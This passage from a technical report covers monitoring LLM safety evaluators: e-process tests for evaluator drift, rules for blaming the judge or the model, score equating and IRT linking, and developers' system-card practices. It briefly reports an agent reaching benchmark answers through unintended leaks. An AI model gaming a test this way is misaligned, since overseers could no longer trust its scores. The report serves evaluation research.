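If the evaluator has not changed, the average gap equals the baseline, so the average multiplier is 1. This holds for any bet, as long as the system chooses it before seeing the next score. The evidence may rise or fall, but its expected value stays at 1.

Suppose the developer stops as soon as the evidence reaches 100. Stopping early cannot raise the expected value above 1, and the evidence is never negative. At most 1 in 100 unchanged streams can therefore ever reach 100, since otherwise those streams alone would push the average above 1. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm for as long as the monitor runs, however often the developer checks it. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues,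 2022) surveys the methods built on e-processes.

Li sets the alarm threshold with a Bonferroni correction. Testing five rated qualities in two directions each takes ten processes, so a threshold of 100 for each process keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%. In general, the threshold is twice the number of rated qualities, divided by the accepted overall chance of a false alarm.

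An ordinary significance test has no such protection. Its guarantee fails if the developer looks at the data to decide when to stop, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out. Each look adds to the risk of a false alarm, just as testing another region does.

The protection usually reduces sensitivity somewhat. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that the standard betting approach often loses substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed in advance. The loss may not be inevitable, since *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) cites a construction that avoids it when the calculations are tractable. For now, a developer who re-scores the anchors only once per release will do better with the paired test.

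### Monitoring the target model by region

The other half of Li's system checks for declines in the target model. It runs a separate e-process for each combination of topic and rated quality to test whether the stronger evaluator's average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its original level. Six topics and five qualities make 30 processes, so the threshold for a 10% chance of a false alarm is 300.

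With a method from *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), the stronger evaluator scores only some outputs and the weaker one fills in the rest. Suppose the stronger evaluator scores 30% of outputs, and for one output the weaker evaluator's score implies a multiplier of 1.02 while the stronger evaluator's would imply 1.10. If the stronger evaluator does not score this output, the multiplier is 1.02. If it does, the system divides the difference of 0.08 by 0.3 and adds the result to 1.02, which gives 1.287. The average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.02 + 0.3 × 1.287, or 1.10, the same as if the stronger evaluator had scored everything. This is the same idea as PPI, with the stronger evaluator in place of the human reviewers.

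Monitoring topics separately matters because an average across them can hide a decline in one. If creative writing makes up a sixth of outputs, a fall of 0.3 in its score lowers the overall average by only 0.05. Li simulated a fall in helpfulness on creative-writing prompts, using responses that the cheap evaluator rated highly and the stronger one did not. When the stronger evaluator scored 10%, 20% or 30% of outputs, a monitor that tracked topics separately detected a mild version of this decline in 2%, 50% and 72% of runs, respectively. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it at any of those rates.

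The regional monitor still missed many declines. Across 28 combinations of topic and quality, its detection rate ranged from 0 to 100%. It was close to zero for complexity, verbosity and every maths combination that Li could test.

Li also tried raising the stronger evaluator's sampling rate in a topic as evidence of a decline built up there. With a starting rate of 10%, this detected the mild decline in 47% of runs, at 28% of the cost of having the stronger evaluator score every output. A constant rate of 20% detected it in 50% of runs at 33% of the cost, so the saving was small. Sampling more heavily where the cheap scores were close to their usual level detected every decline, but cost 87% to 89% as much as scoring everything.

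### The attribution rule

Li's rule combines the two kinds of alarm. It uses a guard window, which is a number of further outputs to wait for after the target-model monitor raises an alarm. The rule returns one of three verdicts:

- "None" if neither the anchors nor the target-model monitor has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" (the evaluator has changed) if the anchors raise an alarm before the target-model monitor does, or within the guard window after it.
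- "System" (the target model has changed) if the target-model monitor raises an alarm and the guard window passes without one from the anchors.

For example, suppose the guard window is 300 outputs and the target-model monitor raises an alarm at output 600. If the anchors raise one at output 850, the verdict is "judge". If they raise one at output 950 or not at all, the verdict is "system".

When both alarms fall within the window, the rule attributes the change to the evaluator, because a changed evaluator makes the target model's scores untrustworthy. A verdict of "judge" therefore does not rule out that the target model declined at the same time.

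Li proves that when only the target model has changed, the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most 10%, however long the guard window is. There is no similar limit on the opposite error, a "system" verdict when the evaluator has changed. If the evaluator becomes harsher, the target model's scores fall too, and the rule returns "system" whenever the target-model monitor raises its alarm too far ahead of the anchors. Li's results show that this error can be very common. Li claims a guarantee against it in the conclusion, but proves only that it becomes less likely with more anchor evidence and a longer guard window.

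### Two real changes of evaluator

Li tested the system on two public datasets with human ratings: HelpSteer2, which contains responses from AI assistants, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. Li used 1,498 outputs from each dataset and simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, with the change after output 300. Each condition was run 60 times. The original stronger evaluator was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

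One real change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the evaluator. Li calls this a silent version bump, though the new evaluator is also a smaller model. The other change kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter prompt, which reserved the top grade for flawless work and told the evaluator to choose the lower of two grades when in doubt. The table shows how far each change moved the average score on the scale from 0 to 1.

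| Dataset and rated quality | New version | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: helpfulness | +0.064 | −0.152 |
| HelpSteer2: correctness | −0.008 | −0.120 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | +0.022 | −0.092 |
| HelpSteer2: complexity | +0.050 | −0.043 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | +0.072 | +0.025 |
| TL;DR: overall | +0.048 | −0.230 |
| TL;DR: accuracy | +0.031 | −0.097 |
| TL;DR: coverage | +0.071 | −0.193 |
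| TL;DR: coherence | +0.037 | −0.134 |

The new version was very slightly harsher on correctness, although Li describes it as uniformly more lenient. Individual scores changed much more than the averages did. Under the stricter prompt, only 45% of the helpfulness scores on HelpSteer2 and 26% of the overall scores on TL;DR stayed the same.

Detecting the new version took a lot of anchor evidence:

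| Anchors | Re-scoring rate | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 outputs | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| 150 | One per 8 outputs | 37 of 60 runs | 23 of 60 runs |
| 200 | One per 5 outputs | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |

With 200 anchors, the median delay was 498 outputs on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or roughly 100 and 110 re-scorings. (Li gives the HelpSteer2 detection rate as 97% in a separate comparison, probably because that figure leaves out two alarms from before the change.)

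The runs with 50 anchors also re-scored them a quarter as often, with only about 45 re-scorings after the change instead of 180, so they do not show that 50 labels are too few. With 200 anchors throughout and the stricter prompt, raising the rate from one re-scoring per 20 outputs to one per 5 cut the median delay from 830 outputs to 430 on HelpSteer2, and from 640 to 202 on TL;DR. Li did not test 50 anchors at the faster rate. They might detect a broad change nearly as well, since a larger set does not by itself produce more re-scorings, but they would cover fewer kinds of output.

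The system never attributed score changes caused by the new evaluator version to the target model. This is limited evidence that it can tell the two apart, because the target-model monitor checks only for falling scores, and the new version mostly raised them.

### When the evaluator becomes harsher

A harsher evaluator is a better test of attribution because it makes an unchanged target model appear to decline. Here, an artificial change made the evaluator harsher, lowering every score by about 0.25. The table shows how often the system returned "system" after this change, with each figure out of 120 runs. In half of those runs, the target model had also declined.

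| Change in the evaluator | Anchors and rate | Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 50, one per 20 outputs | 50 | 98 | 112 |
| Artificial | 200, one per 5 outputs | 50 | 0 | 6 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one per 5 outputs | 50 | 29 | 5 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one per 5 outputs | 150 | 18 | 1 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one per 5 outputs | 300 | 10 | 0 |

With too little anchor evidence, the system usually misidentified the cause. It detected a change, but the alarm for the target model went off about 300 outputs before the alarm for the anchors. A developer with this set-up would be worse off than one with no attribution rule, because the system would attribute the change to the model with unwarranted confidence.

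With 200 anchors and a guard window of 300, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR. (Li writes 240 of 240 for TL;DR, but the results cover two conditions of 60 runs each.) In 7 of the other 10 HelpSteer2 runs, the target model had also declined, so the verdict "system" was incomplete rather than false. The stricter prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR, so the anchors revealed the change sooner there, with a median delay of 205 outputs compared with 370 on HelpSteer2.

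Improving the target-model monitor makes this error more common unless the anchors improve too. In another set of runs on HelpSteer2, with a guard window of 50 and one anchor per 5 outputs, the share of wrongly blamed models rose from 7% to 33% as the stronger evaluator's sampling rate rose from 10% to 30%. Developers who increase the sampling rate should re-score anchors more often or wait longer before blaming the model.

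The system also rarely returned "judge" when the judge had not changed. With 200 anchors, it did so in 2 of 60 runs where nothing had changed and in 2 of 60 where only the target model had declined, on both datasets. It correctly returned "system" for a declining target model in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. In most of the remaining runs, it detected no change. A longer guard window did not change any of these figures, but it delays every "system" verdict.

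This set-up cost about 64% as much as having the stronger evaluator score every output. The cheap evaluator accounted for about 13 percentage points, the stronger evaluator's 30% sample for 30, and the anchors for 20. With a guard window of 300, the total was 68% to 71% on HelpSteer2. A cheaper version, with fewer calls to the stronger evaluator and one anchor per 20 outputs, cost 21% but missed most declines in the target model. These figures exclude human labeling, which would be done once and take just under seven hours for 200 anchors at two minutes each.

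### Why repeated significance tests fail

Li also applied two older methods to the same anchor scores. One was a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent anchors, repeated after each new score. Li calls this the industry default but cites no evidence for this. The z-test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, compared with 3% for the e-process on both. In streams where the evaluator did change, it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR. Its typical delay in detecting a change was much shorter than the e-process's, but that speed is of little use with so many false alarms.

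The other method, Page–Hinkley, adds up deviations from the expected score and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. Li set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams, which kept false alarms to 8% and 3%. With that threshold, Page–Hinkley detected the new version in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process, which needs no unchanged streams to set its threshold.

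### From quality ratings to harm verdicts

HelpSteer2 and TL;DR measure quality rather than safety, and a changed evaluator would be harder to detect from harm verdicts. Suppose the evaluator's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, which reversed the ranking of Models A and B in an earlier example. On an anchor set that is half harmful and half harmless, this moves the average difference between verdicts and labels by only 0.025. The largest shift from Li's new version was almost three times as large.

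Opposite changes in an evaluator's scores on harmful and harmless anchors can cancel in the average. Zhang and Yang found a similar pattern when they replaced one Gemma model with its successor. The new evaluator was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak research proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, but the overall shift was only 0.11.

A safety developer should therefore run separate processes for harmful and harmless anchors. Each type needs one process per direction of change, which makes four in total, and the threshold is then 40 for a 10% chance of a false alarm. If specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.90, the evidence would take roughly 180 re-scorings of harmless anchors to reach 40, even with an ideal bet. That is about 1,800 outputs if half the anchors are harmless and the system re-scores one anchor per 5 outputs. For a test with a fixed set of outputs, re-scoring every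 anchor before and after the test is simpler and faster.

An evaluator change that affects only one topic is even harder to detect, because Li's anchor processes pool all the topics and would dilute it, just as they dilute a local decline in the target model. Separate anchor processes for six topics would leave about 33 of the 200 anchors for each and raise the threshold from 100 to 600.

### What stable anchors cannot rule out

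Stable anchors show that the evaluator still treats old outputs as it used to, but not that it judges a new model's outputs correctly. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when a fixed evaluator loses agreement with human judgment because its inputs have changed. Frozen anchors cannot reveal this. If an unchanged evaluator wrongly marks a new model down for its style, the anchor scores will stay flat, the new model's scores will fall, and Li's rule will return "system". That verdict is correct in that the model's outputs have changed, but the model may be no worse.

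Only human labels on new outputs can show whether the evaluator or the model has changed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company system in which people label about 300 new outputs a week, with extra weight on newer items. In every weekly sample during a large online test, the evaluator agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers kept finding problems that the grading criteria did not cover, which neither anchors nor an agreement score would have revealed.

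Anchors can also mislead if they are unlike the outputs being tested. Zhang and Yang built some of their anchors to be clearly good or clearly flawed. On the anchor set, the new Gemma evaluator was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the old one. On a broader sample, the difference was 0.11 and no longer statistically significant. The anchors correctly indicated a change but overstated its size.

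Another risk is that anchors and their labels leak into a new evaluator's training data, in which case it may score them well and still be worse on everything else. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could correctly identify 29% of the proposals in their study, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. This reflects either earlier exposure or good guesswork, so it does not show that the proposals were in the training data. Asking the evaluator whether it recognises a proposal is not a reliable check. In 36% of cases, the older Gemma model claimed to recognise proposals it could not identify. Sunkavalli instead gave each model the opening of an essay and tested whether it could reproduce the rest. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection showed signs of memorisation. Private anchors are safer than public ones, though a hosted evaluator's provider receives their text every time the developer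 scores them.

Finally, the human standard can change while the anchor labels stay frozen. If the developer tightens its policy and updates the evaluator to match, agreement with the anchors will fall even though the evaluator is working correctly. If the developer does not update the evaluator, agreement will hold steady even though many of the evaluator's verdicts are now wrong. Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient without any change in policy. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) therefore treats a fall in agreement as a possible fault on either side, and investigates the reviewers as well as the evaluator. One way to check the reviewers is to mix some anchors into their normal work without showing them the frozen labels. If their new labels differ systematically from the old ones, the human standard has changed.

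## What happens to old scores when the evaluator is replaced?

When a developer replaces its evaluator, old and new scores are comparable only if one evaluator has judged both the old and new models, or if both evaluators have judged some of the same outputs. For most developers, the best policy is probably to rescore the old model's stored outputs with the new evaluator, because this requires no human labels or statistical conversion. A developer can also convert scores between the two evaluators' scales, but the converted scores keep the old evaluator's mistakes. In its recent system cards, OpenAI mostly retests earlier models alongside the new one, and both OpenAI and Google warn readers against comparing safety scores across cards.

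### Four ways to handle the switch

Suppose a developer has 5,000 scored outputs from Model A, has just collected 5,000 from Model B, and wants to replace the old evaluator in the running example with the new one. For the table, also suppose that each evaluator has the same error rates on both models.

| Policy | Verdicts needed | Raw rates, Model A → Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old evaluator | 5,000 | 13.5% → 10.1% |
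| Rescore Model A's stored outputs with the new evaluator | 10,000 | 20.3% → 17.0% |
| Run both evaluators on Model B for an overlap period | 10,000 | 13.5% → 10.1% (old); 17.0% for Model B (new) |
| Start a new series | 5,000 | 17.0% for Model B only |

**Keeping the old evaluator** is the cheapest policy that allows a comparison. It becomes impossible if a provider withdraws a hosted model, as happened to one of Sunkavalli's 12 evaluators in the middle of a study. A developer that holds the evaluator's weights avoids that risk, but the evaluator may still be too weak for newer target models. A more capable model may produce harm that an older evaluator doesn't recognise, such as exploit code that takes expertise to follow. Suppose both Model A and Model B have a true violation rate of 10%, but the old evaluator's sensitivity is 0.90 on Model A and only 0.50 on Model B. The raw rate would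 fall from 13.5% to 9.5%, and the developer would report a false improvement of four percentage points.

Rescoring the archive takes one more evaluator call for each stored output. The developer must have kept the outputs, not just the rates. Otherwise it has to run the old model again, which is possible only while that model is available and may mean testing a later version of it. Rescoring also fails if the new evaluator treats the two models differently. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that automated judges may favor models from their own developer. This bias could distort a comparison with a competitor's model, even if it cancels out between two generations of the developer's own models.

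Rescoring can also put a model over a limit the developer has set. If the developer released Model A because its raw rate was below 15%, the rescored figure of 20.3% would exceed that limit, although the model has not changed. A limit on the corrected violation rate would not have this problem.

**An overlap period** has to begin before the old evaluator disappears, so it depends on notice from the provider. It preserves the old series for one more generation and provides the data for converting later scores. But a conversion that holds for Model B may not hold for the next model, and errors build up over successive conversions. If four conversions have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 point, a comparison across all four has a standard error of 2 points. If every conversion is 1 point too low, the comparison is off by 4 points.

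**Starting a new series** requires no extra work and doesn't falsely imply that old and new scores are comparable, but the developer then can't say whether Model B is safer than Model A. If every release brings a new evaluator, nobody can compare any two generations, and a developer could hide disappointing scores by changing its evaluator.

A developer can also combine these policies by rescoring Model A with the new evaluator and having the old evaluator score Model B one last time. This takes 15,000 verdicts and gives a raw rate for each evaluator on each model. If each evaluator is better than chance and has the same error rates on both models, the two evaluators must rank the models in the same order, apart from sampling error. So if they clearly disagree about which model is safer, at least one evaluator's error rates have changed between models.

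### Equating graded scores

Equating places scores from two evaluators on one scale. Both evaluators score the same set of outputs, which don't need human labels. Linear equating then treats scores as equivalent if they are equally far from their evaluator's average, measured in standard deviations (SDs):

$$\text{score on old scale} = \text{old mean} + \frac{\text{old SD}}{\text{new SD}}\times(\text{new score} - \text{new mean}).$$

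For example, suppose the old evaluator's grades on the common outputs have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while the new evaluator's have a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A new score of 4.2 is one standard deviation above the new mean, so it converts to 3.0 + (1.0/0.8) × (4.2 − 3.4) = 4.0, which is one standard deviation above the old mean.

Using regression to predict the old score from the new one would pull the predictions towards the average. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.7, regression would turn the 4.2 into 3.7. If it were applied to every output from a new model, extreme scores would be rarer than with the old evaluator.

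Linear equating can produce scores outside the old evaluator's scale. If both evaluators use a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a new score of 1 can convert to 0. Equipercentile equating avoids this by matching scores that have the same percentile rank. Suppose the old evaluator returned a probability of harm, and the developer's threshold of 0.5 flagged 10% of the outputs both evaluators scored. If the top 10% of the new evaluator's probabilities start at 0.62, the equivalent threshold is 0.62. Equipercentile equating works even if the relationship between the two evaluators' scores is curved.

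Equipercentile equating needs more data, especially for rare harms. With 1,000 common outputs, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on only 10 outputs, compared with 100 for a threshold that flags 10%. Whole-number grades can also prevent an exact match. If the new evaluator grades 7% of the outputs as 5 and another 9% as 4, its threshold can flag 7% or 16% of them, but not the 10% that the old one flagged.

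Neither method can restore distinctions that the new evaluator does not make. Zhang and Yang's newer Mistral-Small evaluator gave almost every item the same score, so equating would mostly have magnified noise in the few scores that differed. The conversion also depends on which common outputs are used. Their newer Gemma evaluator was stricter only on weak proposals, so a conversion based mostly on weak proposals would be wrong for strong ones. A developer should therefore draw the common outputs from both the old and the new target model.

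### Why yes/no verdicts need error rates

Linear equating uses a mean and a standard deviation, but for yes/no verdicts the standard deviation follows from the mean. All that remains to match is the share of outputs flagged, and matching it on one set of outputs does not show how the evaluators compare on a set with more or less harm. The earlier equation for the raw rate gives the full relationship. Solving it for the violation rate with the new evaluator, then applying the old evaluator's error rates, gives

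$$\text{old raw rate} = (1-\text{specificity}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{J_{\text{old}}}{J_{\text{new}}}\big[\text{new raw rate} - (1-\text{specificity}_{\text{new}})\big].$$

For Model B, this is 5% + (0.85/0.83) × (17.0% − 12%), or 10.1%, exactly what the old evaluator would have reported.

A developer might instead subtract 6.8 points from every new score, because that is the gap between the two evaluators on Model A. This gives 10.2% for Model B, which is close to correct only because the two evaluators have almost equal values of J. If the new evaluator's sensitivity were 0.72 instead of 0.95, its J would be 0.60 and the gap on Model A would be 4.5 points. Model B's raw rate would be 15.6%, and subtracting 4.5 points would give 11.1%, so the drop from Model A to Model B would appear to be 2.4 points instead of 3.4.

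Estimating this line doesn't always require human labels. Suppose the evaluators also score a set of adversarial prompts on which 30% of outputs are harmful. The old evaluator flags 30.5% of these outputs and the new one 36.9%, compared with 13.5% and 20.3% on the ordinary test. The slope is therefore (30.5 − 13.5) / (36.9 − 20.3), or 1.02, which matches the ratio of the two J values. But this works only if each evaluator has the same error rates on adversarial and ordinary outputs, which is doubtful because error rates vary so much between kinds of input.

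### Linking by item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) models how each score arises, instead of matching scores afterwards. Test designers use it to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) explains that a plain average treats all questions as interchangeable, while IRT gives more credit for answering harder ones. In a safety test, IRT can treat an output's severity like the student's ability and the evaluator like the question.

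The graded response model is the version of IRT for ordered grades. It gives the chance that an evaluator awards an output of severity $s$ a grade of at least $k$:

$$\Pr(\text{grade} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(s-\beta_k)}}.$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the severity at which the evaluator is equally likely to grade above or below that line, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply it separates outputs on either side. If an output has a severity of 1.0, an evaluator whose threshold for a grade of 4 is also 1.0 has a 50% chance of giving it at least a 4. If the replacement evaluator has a threshold of 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 2 for both, that chance rises to 69%. The replacement is stricter, which the model represents as a threshold 0.4 lower.

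Without a link between the two evaluators, the model cannot estimate that difference. Adding 0.4 to every severity and every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the old evaluator has scored only Model A's outputs and the new one only Model B's, higher grades could come from a stricter evaluator or from more harmful outputs. In school tests, anchor items solve this problem. These questions appear on both versions of a test, and the analysis holds their difficulty and sharpness fixed, so any remaining difference in scores reflects the students. Outputs that both evaluators have scored can serve as anchors in the same way, because their severity does not depend on which evaluator scores them.

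Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used a similar link for tests of AI capabilities. They divided each benchmark's questions into sets of at least 100 and fitted an IRT model to each set separately, which put the sets on different scales. Every AI model had answered every question, so they could align the scales by matching the mean and standard deviation of shared estimates, much as in linear equating. They had data from more than 3,000 models, whereas a developer replacing an evaluator has only two evaluators to link.

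With yes/no verdicts from only two evaluators, the data can't show which evaluator is noisier. Each has a threshold and a sharpness, which makes four unknowns, but the outputs they both scored supply only three independent figures: the shares flagged by both, by only the old one and by only the new one. A third evaluator, repeated scoring with different prompts or some human labels would supply the missing information.

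### The graded response model applied to evaluators

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used repeated scoring in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Seven evaluators from four model families rated summaries, chatbot responses and generated images. Each evaluator used four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The prompt versions served as the test items. Each had its own thresholds and sharpness, but all four shared one estimate of each output's quality.

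The study checked whether each evaluator was consistent before comparing it with people. It measured how much the spread of estimated quality within each grade varied between prompt versions, and accepted variation below 10%. It also required at least 70% of the variation in the quality estimates to reflect real differences between outputs rather than uncertainty.

No evaluator met both standards for every quality it rated. GPT-4o-mini's variation between prompts was 4% for the relevance of summaries but 60% for their fluency. For images, variation ranged from 16% to 132% across all the evaluators. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models were consistently more stable on text, but in their own HelpSteer2 results, the larger of two Qwen models was less stable than the smaller one on three of the five qualities. Replacing an evaluator with a bigger model from the same family therefore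 doesn't guarantee steadier scores.

A prompt that works better for one evaluator may work worse for another. With detailed instructions and a request to reason before answering, the variation in GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a chatbot sounded fell from 28% to 1%. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the request to reason made all five chatbot ratings less consistent than they were with detailed instructions alone.

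In Choi and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, the quality that evaluators perceived in text generally rose with the human score, but at a different rate. They suggest that rescaling might partly correct this. For images, perceived quality sometimes levelled off or fell as the human score rose. No equating function can correct that, because the evaluator and the humans are measuring different things.

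These results concern quality, not harm, and the method does not by itself link two generations of target model. Choi and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rather than using anchor items. That is reasonable for comparing evaluators on the same outputs, but fitting the model separately to Model A's outputs and Model B's would set both averages close to 0 and hide any improvement.

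They also describe the estimated quality as an intrinsic property of the output, which seems too strong. The estimate reflects what one evaluator's ratings have in common across four almost identical prompts. If the evaluator gives a certain style lower ratings under all four, the model will treat outputs in that style as lower quality.

### Converted scores keep the old mistakes

Equating estimates the score the old evaluator would have given. This is useful for continuing a chart, but it does not measure how harmful a model is. In the running example, the conversion for Model B was exact and gave 10.1%, but the true violation rate is 6%.

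Equating can undo an improvement in the evaluator. Suppose the old evaluator passes harmful responses that include a warning, and the new one flags them. Of 1,000 outputs that both score, the old evaluator flags 90 and the new one flags 125, and the extra 35 are all harmful. Equipercentile equating would treat the extra flags as mere strictness and raise the new evaluator's threshold until it flagged only 90. It would make the same change if all 35 were false alarms, and then the change would probably help. The scores are identical in both cases, so human labels are needed to tell which evaluator is right.

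The most useful outputs to label for this purpose are the ones the evaluators disagree on, because outputs they agree on add equally to both error counts. If both evaluators score 1,000 of Model A's outputs and make their errors independently, they would disagree on about 156. Reviewers could label these in just over five hours at two minutes each.

| Truth, according to reviewers | Old evaluator right | New evaluator right |
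|---|---|---|
| Harmful (about 14 outputs) | 4 or 5 | 9 or 10 |
| Harmless (about 142 outputs) | 103 | 40 |

The new evaluator catches more harm but raises many more false alarms. A developer may still prefer it for finding dangerous outputs, but perhaps not for tracking a low violation rate. These labels miss errors that both evaluators make, so estimating the violation rate still requires a wider sample and one of the corrections described earlier.

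### What developers publish

OpenAI's system cards come closest to the rescoring policy, except that OpenAI tests the earlier models again instead of reusing stored outputs. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant as its main comparison, and the GPT-6 Astra card uses GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can compare models within each card, but a longer trend is hard to build because the comparison model keeps changing. Model names also do not identify which version OpenAI tested, since two releases called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once in different products in August 2026, and OpenAI distinguished them by month.

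OpenAI's warnings about comparing cards have become broader. In April 2026, the note above the main safety table in the GPT-5.5 card gave only later model versions and ordinary variation as reasons figures might differ from those published earlier. By August, the equivalent note included the same general warning about changing policies, graders and datasets as the GPT-6 Astra card.

The cards contain an example of such a change. In August, the main metric on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of challenging conversations based on real use, checked whether a model's output broke policy. In September, it checked the model's response and its actions. The benchmark kept its name, but a model could now fail for an action that the earlier metric might not have counted. OpenAI also called its August jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the jailbreak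 test, and noted that when there are many attack attempts, the grader has to be robust as well as the model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* similarly warns that its automated safety results are not directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards, because the company refined the evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives and also updated the test prompts. Since the evaluator and the prompts changed together, readers cannot tell from the published scores how much each change affected the results. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* has a similar note about capability benchmarks.

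The online version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, reports safety results as percentage changes from an earlier Gemini model. False alarms cancel out of this change if the same evaluator scored both models with the same error rates. But readers can't work out either model's violation rate from the change alone, or tell whether a small change matters.

OpenAI has also run old and new tests side by side. By 2025, its models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so it published the same models' results on both that set and the harder Production Benchmarks. It also announced that it would soon stop publishing results on the older set. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models had saturated them. It had still reported tests of both kinds a month earlier.

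In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports checking its automated grader against human judgment, though for factual errors rather than harm. People agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. Inspecting disagreements is a sensible way to find out who is right, but a single agreement figure does not show whether the grader was equally accurate on GPT-5 and on the older models. OpenAI's researchers also read outputs after gpt-5-main scored significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, and judged the violations to be of low severity. Reviewing outputs only when scores get worse would tend to excuse bad results and leave good ones unchecked.

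OpenAI adjusts its scores on health questions for length because longer answers can earn more credit. For HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of AI, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. The card also gives the unadjusted score and the average length, so readers could apply a different adjustment if OpenAI changed its formula. Publishing raw rates next to corrected ones would let readers do the same for safety scores.

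Developers sometimes revise scores after publication. Anthropic lowered a web-research score in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved checking process found 11 answers that the system had reached in unintended ways. It reran those questions with the leaks removed, and 8 were still answered correctly. For a single-agent version of the system, it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, so the other configurations' scores may still be inflated by answers the new process would have caught.

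After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions to the card's appendix. Comparing its old and new scores shows how much the change of test moved the score for this model. Checking whether a gap of a given size between models' scores means the same on both versions would require both scores for at least one more model, with a clearly different rate of misbehaviour.

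## When and how should an evaluator be recalibrated?

A developer should consider recalibrating an evaluator when human labels on current outputs show that its verdicts have become less accurate. If the developer only needs an overall violation rate, a correction such as PPI++ can account for the new errors without changing the evaluator, so older scores stay comparable. Recalibration becomes worthwhile when individual verdicts matter, for example because they decide which outputs people review, or when the verdicts have become so poor that the correction gains little from them. The developer should then start with the smallest change that fixes the problem.

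The table lists the main remedies, from the smallest change to the largest. The label numbers are rough, and rare harms push them up.

| Remedy | What it repairs | Human labels | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | An evaluator that is too strict or too lenient overall | One or two hundred | Comparability of raw rates |
| New mapping from scores to probabilities | Probabilities that don't match how often harm occurs | About 100 for a simple mapping, over 1,000 for a flexible one | Thresholds set on the old probabilities |
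| Revised prompt | Vague or outdated instructions | A few hundred | Verdicts that used to be right |
| Retraining | Harm that the evaluator cannot recognise | Thousands | Any of its earlier behaviour |

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the developer raises the new evaluator's threshold before testing Model B, whose violation rate is 6%. Raising the threshold lowers the evaluator's sensitivity and raises its specificity.

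| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Youden's J | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Harmful outputs caught, of 60 | 57 | 51 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, of 940 | 113 | 47 |
| Raw rate | 17.0% | 9.8% |
| Squared correlation with human labels | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The higher threshold is better for measuring the violation rate because it raises the squared correlation, which determines how much PPI++ gains from the verdicts. It is worse for finding dangerous outputs because it misses nine instead of three. It also lowers J, so choosing the threshold that maximises J, as medical researchers often do, would favour the lower threshold, which is worse for measurement.

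To set a threshold for a specificity of 0.95, the developer finds the score that 5% of labelled harmless outputs exceed. With 200 such outputs, only about ten score above the threshold, so the true specificity could easily be 3 percentage points higher or lower. No threshold will work well if the evaluator gives harmful and harmless outputs similar scores.

### Mapping scores to probabilities

Logistic scaling, usually called Platt scaling, adjusts an evaluator's probability of harm, $s$, with two numbers:

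$$\text{calibrated probability} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\,+\,b)}}.$$

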